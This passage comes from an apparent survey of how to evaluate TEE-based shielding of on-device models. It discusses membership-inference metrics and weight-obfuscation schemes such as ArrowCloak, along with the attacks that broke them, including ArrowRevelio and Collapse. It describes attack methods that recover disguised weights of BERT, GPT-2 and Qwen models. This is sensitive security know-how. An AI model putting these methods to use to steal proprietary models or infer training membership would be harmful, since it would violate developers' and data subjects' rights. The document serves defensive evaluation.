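In a linear classifier, confidence rises and falls with the distance from *x* to the decision boundary, so an attacker who can measure the distance knows how confident the classifier is. The attacker can measure it from labels alone by starting from an image that the model labels differently, then moving along the boundary towards *x* until no closer point can be found. Deep networks aren't linear, but Choquette-Choo and colleagues expected the relationship to hold roughly, and their results support this. On CIFAR-100, the boundary attack was 88.0% accurate, compared with 88.1% for an attack that used confidence scores and 83.5% for the label rule.

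Li and Zhang found the same effect in their boundary attack. For their most overfitted CIFAR-10 model, the smallest change that flipped the label averaged 1.08 for members and 0.11 for non-members. The attacker needs no data of his own because he can set the threshold with images of random noise.

The drawback is the number of queries. Choquette-Choo and colleagues needed about 2,500 per record to match the best attack with confidence scores, which would take more than five minutes per record on a ResNet18 in Zhang and colleagues' enclave. That is acceptable for checking one patient, but 10,000 records would take more than a month. With fewer than 100 queries, Choquette-Choo and colleagues still beat the label rule by four points, and *OSLO* (2024) presents a one-shot attack.

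Choquette-Choo and colleagues also broke defences that hide confidence without changing labels. MemGuard adds noise to the scores. On hospital records from Texas, it reduced the accuracy of a score-based attack from 84.0% to 50.0%, but an attack that added noise to the records and observed the labels stayed at 80.3%. They recommend comparing confidence attacks with the label rule. If a confidence attack scores well below it, the defence is probably masking the signal rather than removing it. A TEE that returns only labels is a defence of this kind, and the 50% baseline fails this check.

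These numbers come from victims that memorised a lot, often because the researchers trained them on only a few thousand records. The leak shrinks as the training set grows, and it also depends on how the developer fine-tunes a public model. When Choquette-Choo and colleagues retrained only the last layer, every attack fell to the level of the label rule. Retraining the whole network, as was done for the victims in the re-test, leaked more. Differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can influence training, and very strong regularisation consistently reduced the leak but lowered accuracy. Both change the training and don't depend on where the network runs.

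### Finding a few members for certain

Average accuracy can also misjudge an attack. Suppose a tester has 1,000 patients whose records are in the training data and 1,000 whose records are not. Attacker A recognises ten members with certainty, because their records are unusual, and flips a coin for everyone else. On average he gets 10 + 995 = 1,005 answers right, an accuracy of 50.25%. Attacker B has a 60% chance of being right about each patient but can't tell which of his answers are correct.

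Anyone B names as a member has a 40% chance of not being one, even though B looks far more dangerous than A. If the tester allows only one of the 1,000 non-members to be wrongly named, A can still name all ten of his members, but B can keep only one in 400 of his "in" answers, which leaves him with one or two members.

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien et al., 2021) therefore recommends fixing the false-positive rate, the share of non-members the attacker wrongly identifies as members, at a low value such as 0.1%. The score is then the true-positive rate, the share of members the attacker correctly identifies. In the example, A scores at least 1% and B scores 0.15%.

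They found the same reversal in a real attack. On a CIFAR-10 network with 92% test accuracy, an attack that guessed "in" for images with a low loss was 60% accurate. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the attack should be most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it found no members.

"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" introduces LiRA, an attack that identifies about ten times as many training records at low false-positive rates as earlier attacks. The attacker trains many models on random subsets of his data, so that some are trained on the record in question and others are not. He then computes each model's loss on the record, fits a bell curve to each group's losses, and checks which curve better explains the target model's loss.

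The label rule is also weak by this stricter measure. On the re-test's ResNet18 for CIFAR-100, it flags nearly every member but also 61.69% of the non-members. An attacker who keeps a random few of the flagged records, to stay at 0.1% false positives, would find about 0.16% of members. Carlini and colleagues left open whether better label-only attacks do well at low false-positive rates. If they don't, a fully shielded model would be safer than its average score suggests, and the difference from partial shielding could be larger. An attacker with a good copy can compute a loss for every record and use those losses to try LiRA, while an attacker on a fully shielded model has no direct way to see the loss.

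No published test of partial shielding appears to report the true-positive rate at a fixed, low false-positive rate. Mo and colleagues used precision, Ait Messaoud and colleagues used AUC, and *TensorShield* and Zhang and colleagues used average accuracy. None of the four membership measures in Zhang and colleagues' 2024 re-test fixes the false-positive rate, although they cite Carlini and colleagues for how they divide their data. They had enough images to fix it at a low value. If their four parts are equal, each CIFAR-10 part holds 15,000 images, so a rate of 0.1% allows 15 false alarms.

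The measure has become standard elsewhere. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) makes it the main score for privacy audits, gives 0.1% as an example, and reserves balanced accuracy for cases where both kinds of error are equally harmful. *DIME* (2026), a paper on image generators, uses 1%.

*Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (2026) applies the measure to a genomics challenge run by NIST, the US standards agency. Under weak differential privacy, one attack found 30.77% of the members with at most 1% false positives, and another found none. Under strong differential privacy, neither found any. The test had only 116 labelled records, so it could not have measured a rate as low as 0.1%.

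In tests on text, if the members and non-members differ in topic or style, a classifier can separate them without using the model, and the true zero point is then above 50%. *When Routing Reveals Membership* (2026) trains four such "blind" classifiers on the words, characters and surface statistics of its test documents, to confirm that they can't separate the two groups.

### When the answer is more than a label

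The low baselines also depend on the assumption that the TEE returns only a label. Zhang and colleagues base this assumption on their survey of Android apps, in which they manually checked the output of the three most downloaded apps for each of eight tasks.

Apps for several of those tasks return more than a label. Those that read text from photographs or transcribe speech return whole sentences, and face and hand trackers usually return positions. One app listed under speech recognition seems, from its name, to turn text into speech instead. Each answer from such apps can give an attacker much more information than one class out of ten.

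In the re-test, the attacker on an unshielded model infers membership from the victim's own confidence scores. If a fully shielded model also returned those scores, the attacker could run the same attack on it and get the same result, 69.6% on average. The full-shielding and no-shielding baselines would then be identical for that attack, and one shield could score better than another only through a weakness in the test.

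Generated text gives even more information. A label out of 100 classes carries at most 6.6 bits. A 100-token answer from a language model with a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, such as Llama 3, could carry up to about 1,700 bits, though real text is predictable and carries far less.

More answers do not always make a better copy, however. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) varied the budget of four theft attacks from 100 to 10,000 queries. The copies' capability stayed level for one attack, rose slightly for another and fell for the other two. At the largest budget, the first two attacks produced copies with lower fidelity and output quality. The largest budget may not be the attacker's best, so a full-shielding baseline for a language model needs several budgets and at least two measures.

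### What the TEE can promise

Designers of shielding schemes can reasonably reply that a TEE can't guarantee more protection than full shielding provides. Zhang and colleagues don't aim to prevent leaks through the model's answers and treat defences against them as a separate problem. *Amulet* limits its scope in the same way.

A fully shielded model is the right zero point for judging how a network is split, because a partial scheme shouldn't be penalized for a leak that full shielding has too. For example, a membership inference attack that beats the 50% baseline doesn't show that the exposed layers leaked anything, since it might also beat that baseline against the fully shielded model. But the attackers on the two models must be equally capable.

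A developer deciding whether to ship a model at all needs a different answer, because a model that leaks no more than a fully shielded one is still unsafe if the fully shielded one leaks. Atrey and colleagues' experiments show that hiding the weights can do little to stop some attacks. Their attacker wants to know which answers a model can give, such as the credit card offers a bank makes. With 100 random queries, he found every class that a neural network for recognising human activities could return. Access to the model's parameters brought little more leakage. It mainly saved time, as the attack took 0.09 seconds with full access and 18 seconds without, when he had to fill in inputs that the model didn't use.

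Atrey and colleagues' remedy is a detector on the device that learns what normal use looks like and flags everything else. It recognised adversarial use with 89% accuracy in fewer than 50 queries. They assume that the attacker can't inspect the memory of a running program, which a TEE could help to guarantee. The attackers in their study send random inputs or slightly altered copies of a real one. An attacker who steals a model by querying it with ordinary photographs would probably be harder to distinguish from a customer.

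## ArrowCloak: a language-model scheme tested, passed and then broken

Even with a fair baseline, a test reveals only the leaks that its attack can exploit. ArrowCloak, which disguises a language model's weights, is the clearest example. In August 2025 its designers reported that an attacker did only 10% better against it than against full shielding. A year later, another team recovered almost the whole model from the same kind of exposed weights without querying it.

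### How ArrowMatch beat five disguises

ArrowCloak comes from *Game of Arrows*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025. The paper begins with eight earlier schemes that disguise a network's weights before the GPU receives them. Seven of them treat each column of a weight matrix separately, scaling it, moving it to another position or adding something to it, because the TEE can undo such changes with little computation. The eighth, GroupCover, mixes columns together, which requires far more work from the TEE.

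Scaling and shuffling don't change the direction of a column, and fine-tuning hardly changes it. The researchers measured this with cosine distance, which is 0 for two vectors that point the same way and 1 for two at right angles. On average, a fine-tuned column was 0.0006, or about two degrees, from the public column it started as. The next closest public column was 0.80 away. Their attack, ArrowMatch, uses this gap to put the columns back in order, then uses the victim's answers to correct their lengths.

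The attacker was much the same as in the 2024 re-test, with equal access to the public model and the same 1% limit on labels. The victim models were BERT-Base and GPT2-Base (small language models), GPT2-XL (a larger one with 1.5 billion weights) and ViT-Base (an image transformer). The researchers fine-tuned them on three image datasets and four language tasks, for twelve combinations in all. The table gives the accuracy of the attacker's copy in three of them.

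| Scheme | What it does to the exposed weights | ViT-Base, CIFAR-100 | BERT-Base, SST-2 | GPT2-XL, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOTER | Scales them, and keeps 20% in the TEE | 87.77% | 90.37% | 94.72% |
| TSQP | Scales them, after training that pushes them away from the public model | 86.77% | 91.06% | 95.18% |
| TransLinkGuard | Shuffles them | 89.89% | 91.74% | 94.95% |
| Tempo | Scales and shuffles them | 89.86% | 91.28% | 94.95% |
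| ShadowNet | Scales and shuffles them, and adds masks | 89.50% | 91.40% | 94.95% |
| Full shielding | | 44.08% | 55.28% | 66.97% |
| No shielding | | 92.76% | 91.86% | 94.95% |

Over all twelve combinations, the copies were 1.67 times as accurate as copies made under full shielding, compared with 1.70 times for copies of unshielded models. In removing the disguise, the attack put at least 99.98% of the columns back in the right place, and the lengths it estimated were on average within 2% of the true ones. The abstract's claim of recovering the private weights with over 98% accuracy is based on these two results, not on a direct comparison of the weights.

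*Game of Arrows* also tested a cruder attacker, who copies the disguised weights and trains from there. His copies were only 0.64 times as accurate as those made under full shielding, and many did no better than guessing. The papers introducing TransLinkGuard, TSQP and Tempo had used this attack to show that their schemes worked. But any attacker can ignore the exposed weights and start from the public model, which gives him a ratio of 1. A ratio well below 1 therefore means that the attacker chose a poor starting point, and is little evidence of the disguise's strength.

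### ArrowCloak and the tests it passed

ArrowCloak changes the directions as well. For each layer, the TEE or the developer's server draws a secret vector *v*, a random mixture of the layer's own columns. Each column *w*ᵢ then gets its own secret numbers *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ, and the GPU receives

ŵᵢ = *p*ᵢ*w*ᵢ + *q*ᵢ*v*

in shuffled order. To correct the GPU's results, the TEE has to multiply the layer's input by the single vector *v*, which takes far less work than multiplying it by the whole weight matrix. On a desktop computer with Intel SGX, predictions were on average 2.83 times as fast as with the whole model in the enclave.

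The designers ran ArrowMatch against ArrowCloak with the same settings as before. The copies were on average 1.10 times as accurate as under full shielding, compared with 1.65 times for the best earlier scheme in each case. The average stayed at 1.10 with more data, up to half the size of the victim's training set. For models fine-tuned with LoRA, the ratio was 1.01. The exposed columns had a cosine distance of about 0.90 from their originals, which is close to the 1.00 of random vectors and more than 900 times the distance under earlier schemes.

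The average of 1.10 includes some larger gains. In five of the twelve cases, ArrowMatch's copies scored more than five points higher than copies made under full shielding. For BERT-Base on SST-2, the copy reached 73.51%, compared with 55.28% under full shielding. ArrowCloak would have failed that case by the tight tolerance that Zhang and colleagues appear to have used in their search for safe settings. For GPT2-Base on SST-2, the copies scored 52.87% under ArrowCloak and 48.85% under full shielding. Both scores are close to that of always answering "positive", so, as in TEESlice's language tests, their similarity is not evidence of protection.

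In addition to the test, the designers argued that recovering the weights is as hard as Learning with Errors (LWE), a problem on which much modern cryptography rests. In LWE, an attacker sees many linear equations with small random errors and must find the hidden solution. If the argument held, it would also cover attacks that nobody had thought of yet.

### What the shared vector gave away

*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, released in August 2026, assumes a weaker version of the attacker in *Game of Arrows*. This attacker has the public model and the exposed weights, but no queries, labelled data or secret keys. The researchers, at the University of Southern California and MIT, call their attack ArrowRevelio.

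The weakness is that every column in a layer gets a multiple of the same vector. Suppose two columns are (2, −3, 6) and (−6, 2, 3), and *v* is (10, 10, 10). Adding 4*v* to the first column and 3*v* to the second gives

(42, 37, 46) and (24, 32, 33)

The first now points about 61 degrees away from its original, and the second about 87 degrees. An attacker who compares them with the public model one at a time finds nothing useful. But both exposed columns lie within eight degrees of *v*. In a real layer, hundreds of columns lean toward a common direction, so an attacker can estimate that direction and remove it from each column. What is left of each column again resembles its public counterpart. In the three classifiers the researchers examined in detail, the estimated direction was within 0.032 degrees of the true one.

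ArrowRevelio matched 99.92% to 100% of the columns correctly in each of the six models the researchers attacked. The table compares its results with those of ArrowMatch on three of the same tasks. Each team trained its own victim models, so small differences between the results mean little.

| Model and task | Full shielding | ArrowMatch on ArrowCloak | ArrowRevelio on ArrowCloak | Victim attacked by ArrowRevelio | Fidelity of ArrowRevelio's copy |
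|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, CIFAR-100 | 44.08% | 55.23% | 90.78% | 92.37% | 94.39% |
| BERT-Base, SST-2 | 55.28% | 73.51% | 91.86% | 91.63% | 99.54% |
| GPT2-Base, SST-2 | 48.85% | 52.87% | 91.06% | 90.83% | 97.94% |

The attack took about 12 seconds on BERT, and the copy's answers differed from the victim's on only four of the 872 test sentences. The attack also worked on a model that outlines polyps in medical images, where 98.35% of the copy's output matched the victim's. Copies of two image generators were less exact. They produced recognisably the same pictures as their victims, but with structural similarity scores of 0.61 and 0.85, where 1 is identical.

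Passing a fixed set of attacks shows resistance only to those attacks. The earlier test could not have found this leak, because ArrowMatch looks at each column separately and the leak was in what the columns had in common. ArrowCloak was also designed to defeat that column-by-column comparison. Its designers' measurement of direction distances had the same limit, since it confirmed only that the scheme made the change they intended.

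The choice of attack can even reverse the apparent effect of model size. ArrowCloak's designers noted that it protected GPT2-XL especially well, with a ratio of 0.90. But *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* predicts that larger models should be more exposed, because the common direction becomes easier to find as the weight matrices get wider.

### Why the hardness argument failed

The cryptographic argument should have covered attacks like this one, but it had three faults. The most basic is that its reduction went in the wrong direction. To show that a scheme is as hard to break as LWE, its designers have to prove that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve LWE. ArrowCloak's designers instead rewrote their scheme in the form of an LWE problem, which doesn't show that it is hard to break, because easy problems can be written in that form too.

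The second fault is an arithmetic error. LWE uses whole numbers, so the designers multiplied each matrix by the same large factor and rounded the results. One side of their equation contains a product of two of these matrices, so it is multiplied by the factor twice, while the other side is multiplied by it only once, and the two sides are no longer equal.

The third concerns randomness. Standard LWE requires a uniformly random public matrix and errors that don't depend on it. In ArrowCloak, the victim's weights determine both the exposed matrix and the "errors", which are the changes that fine-tuning made. (In July 2026, Chiang and others had independently pointed out a flaw in the LWE argument in a paper called *MOSAIC*, but they did not attack the scheme.)

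The designers had checked that the errors follow a bell curve, as LWE usually assumes, and took p-values above 0.05 to mean that they did. When the later team repeated the check, all 73 protected layers of BERT passed, but only one of 48 passed in the ViT trained on CIFAR-100, and none passed in the two image generators. Passing did not protect BERT, where the attack recovered the position of every column.

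### More shared vectors

The obvious repair is to add a mixture of several secret vectors to each column instead of a multiple of a single secret vector. The researchers tried this on BERT, whose columns have 768 entries.

| Secret vectors per layer | Columns matched correctly | Fidelity of the copy | TEE work, as a share of running the protected layers inside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.54% | 0.2% |
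| 64 | 100% | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.05% | 100% |

The repair defeats the attack only when the TEE does as much arithmetic as it would to run those layers itself. In the table, the share of columns matched stays near 100% while the copy becomes useless, so it is a poor measure by itself. The fidelity figures come from an attacker with no labels. An attacker who could also query the phone might train the copy further, so the middle rows may overstate the protection.

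ArrowRevelio depends on having the right public model. With a GPT-2 that someone else had trained from scratch, it matched 0.09% of the columns, and the copy's accuracy fell to 51.83%. The attacker can tell the model is wrong because the matches are much less clear-cut.

### One formula for many schemes

Each of these attacks answers one kind of disguise. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, a paper from Tsinghua University released in September 2026, tries to cover a whole family at once. Its researchers identify four basic steps: changing a few scattered weights, adding mixtures of a few shared vectors, scaling columns and shuffling them. They prove that any affordable combination of these steps, in any order, simplifies to

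*W*exposed = (*W* + *S* + *L*) *D* Π

where *W* holds the private weights, *S* the scattered changes and *L* the shared-vector mixtures, while *D* scales the columns and Π shuffles them. Seven published schemes fit this form. SOTER and TSQP use only *D*, TransLinkGuard uses only Π, Magnitude and NNSplitter use only *S*, and ArrowCloak uses everything except *S*.

The seventh is LoRO, which uses only *L*. In *LoRO* (2025), Xiong, Sun and colleagues broke earlier schemes with an attack that uses public weights, then proposed disguising every weight with masks built from a few shared factors. They report a ratio of 0.94 for copies of their own protected models, compared with at least 3.37 for earlier schemes.

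The Tsinghua researchers built an attack, Collapse, for the full formula. They tested it on BERT-Base, ViT-Base and two Qwen2.5 language models with about 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, in ten combinations of model and task. Across five published schemes and the full formula, the attack's copies were on average 1.45 times as accurate as copies made under full shielding, compared with 1.46 times for copies of unshielded models. LoRO's ratio was also 1.45. Copies of models protected by ArrowCloak averaged 90.33% accuracy, compared with 91.11% for copies of unshielded models.

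Collapse, unlike ArrowMatch and ArrowRevelio, uses several disguised versions of the same weights. The device's owner can record a new version each time the TEE replaces its secret numbers, and comparing the versions may reveal what a single one hides. Designers often have the TEE replace these numbers from time to time, assuming it makes attacks harder, but with disguises of this kind, frequent replacement can weaken the protection. A test that shows the attacker only one version would miss this.

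The paper also offers a standard way of stating a test. The tester declares two budgets, *T* for the number of disguised versions the attacker may record and *B* for the number of labelled examples he may use. The attacker knows the scheme and the public model, and may use any practical method. He wins if

accuracy of the copy ≥ accuracy of the victim − δ

with δ set at five percentage points. This improves on a list of named attacks, because a scheme fails as soon as anyone finds a method that wins within the budgets. Designers can also save themselves a test, since a new combination of the same four steps is already covered by the formula and the attack on it.

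But the winning condition is lenient towards the defence. In these experiments the unshielded copies averaged about 91% accuracy and the fully shielded ones about 63%. A copy with 85% accuracy would count as a failed attack, even though the exposed weights had given the attacker about 22 percentage points. The 2024 re-test instead set its pass mark relative to full shielding, and the scheme would fail it. The winning condition also doesn't cover fidelity, transfer rates or membership inference.

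The formula doesn't cover every design. TEESlice exposes only public weights, and GroupCover mixes columns in a way that none of the four steps can reproduce. The researchers suspect GroupCover has its own weakness. Because it groups columns by how close they are, an attacker might guess the groups from the public model.

They also propose two new steps, which mix the columns and rows of a matrix in small groups. Against a defence that includes these steps, Collapse had an average ratio of 1.00, though it still did much better than the full-shielding baseline in one case, with 66.94% against 51.17% for the smaller Qwen model on SST-2. They ran Collapse unchanged and left an attack on the new steps to future work. Like ArrowCloak in 2025, the new defence has passed a test with an attack made for its predecessors. Its designers acknowledge this and claim no general security for it.

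### What three other papers assume

Three papers from the same period make quite different assumptions about the attacker.

| Paper | Public weights | Attack adapted to the defence | Query budget | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Amulet* (December 2025) | Not among the attacker's stated resources | Relies on a proof meant to cover any attack | Unlimited, with any inputs | A proof for secrecy; speed and accuracy of the protected model |
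| *MirageNet* (January 2026) | Yes | Partly: known similarity attacks, plus a search for decoys | 500 to 30,000 | Accuracy of the copy relative to full shielding |
| Saini and colleagues (February 2026) | Not needed | Yes, aimed at reused noise | Stated as time: about six minutes for one layer | Recovery of a layer's secrets |

*Amulet* has the largest query budget and the least coverage of public models. The TEE multiplies each weight matrix on both sides by secret random matrices, and the GPU then runs the whole network in this disguised form. The TEE takes part only at the beginning and end of each prediction. A prediction takes 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as in an unprotected model. The designers give an information-theoretic proof that the disguised weights reveal nothing about the originals.

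As with ArrowCloak, the proof has to match the data the GPU handles. Amulet's equations have the GPU compute a transformer's true attention scores, which measure how strongly each word bears on each other word, with only the order of the words shuffled. These scores give an attacker more than the label a fully shielded model returns, although Amulet's stated goal is to reveal no more than full shielding does. An attack adapted to Amulet would start with those scores.

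Saini and colleagues' attack is the most closely adapted to its target, the reuse of stored noise. It needs no public model, so unlike ArrowMatch and ArrowRevelio, it also threatens developers who train from scratch.

*MirageNet* nominally assumes the strongest attacker, one who knows the scheme, has the public model and may hold up to 10% of the training data. Copies of models protected by its split and shuffled filters were only 0.56 times as accurate as copies made under full shielding, and they were less accurate at every query budget from 500 to 30,000.

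A ratio of 0.56 suggests the same mistake as the cruder attack in *Game of Arrows*, since the attacker would have done better by ignoring the exposed weights. A comparison with the 2024 re-test also supports this reading. MirageNet's designers report that protecting a quarter to a third of the layers usually brings the attacker close to random guessing, but in the re-test, an attacker who could read a similar share of a network built copies with more than 70% accuracy on average.

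The published algorithm also draws one set of mixing numbers for a whole layer, so it shifts every filter in the layer by the same amount. The attack that broke ArrowCloak exploited a shared component of this kind, and the designers list no attack that looks for one. An attacker would still have to undo the shuffling inside each filter. The designers concede that a highly adaptive attacker with many labels might approach the accuracy possible under full shielding.
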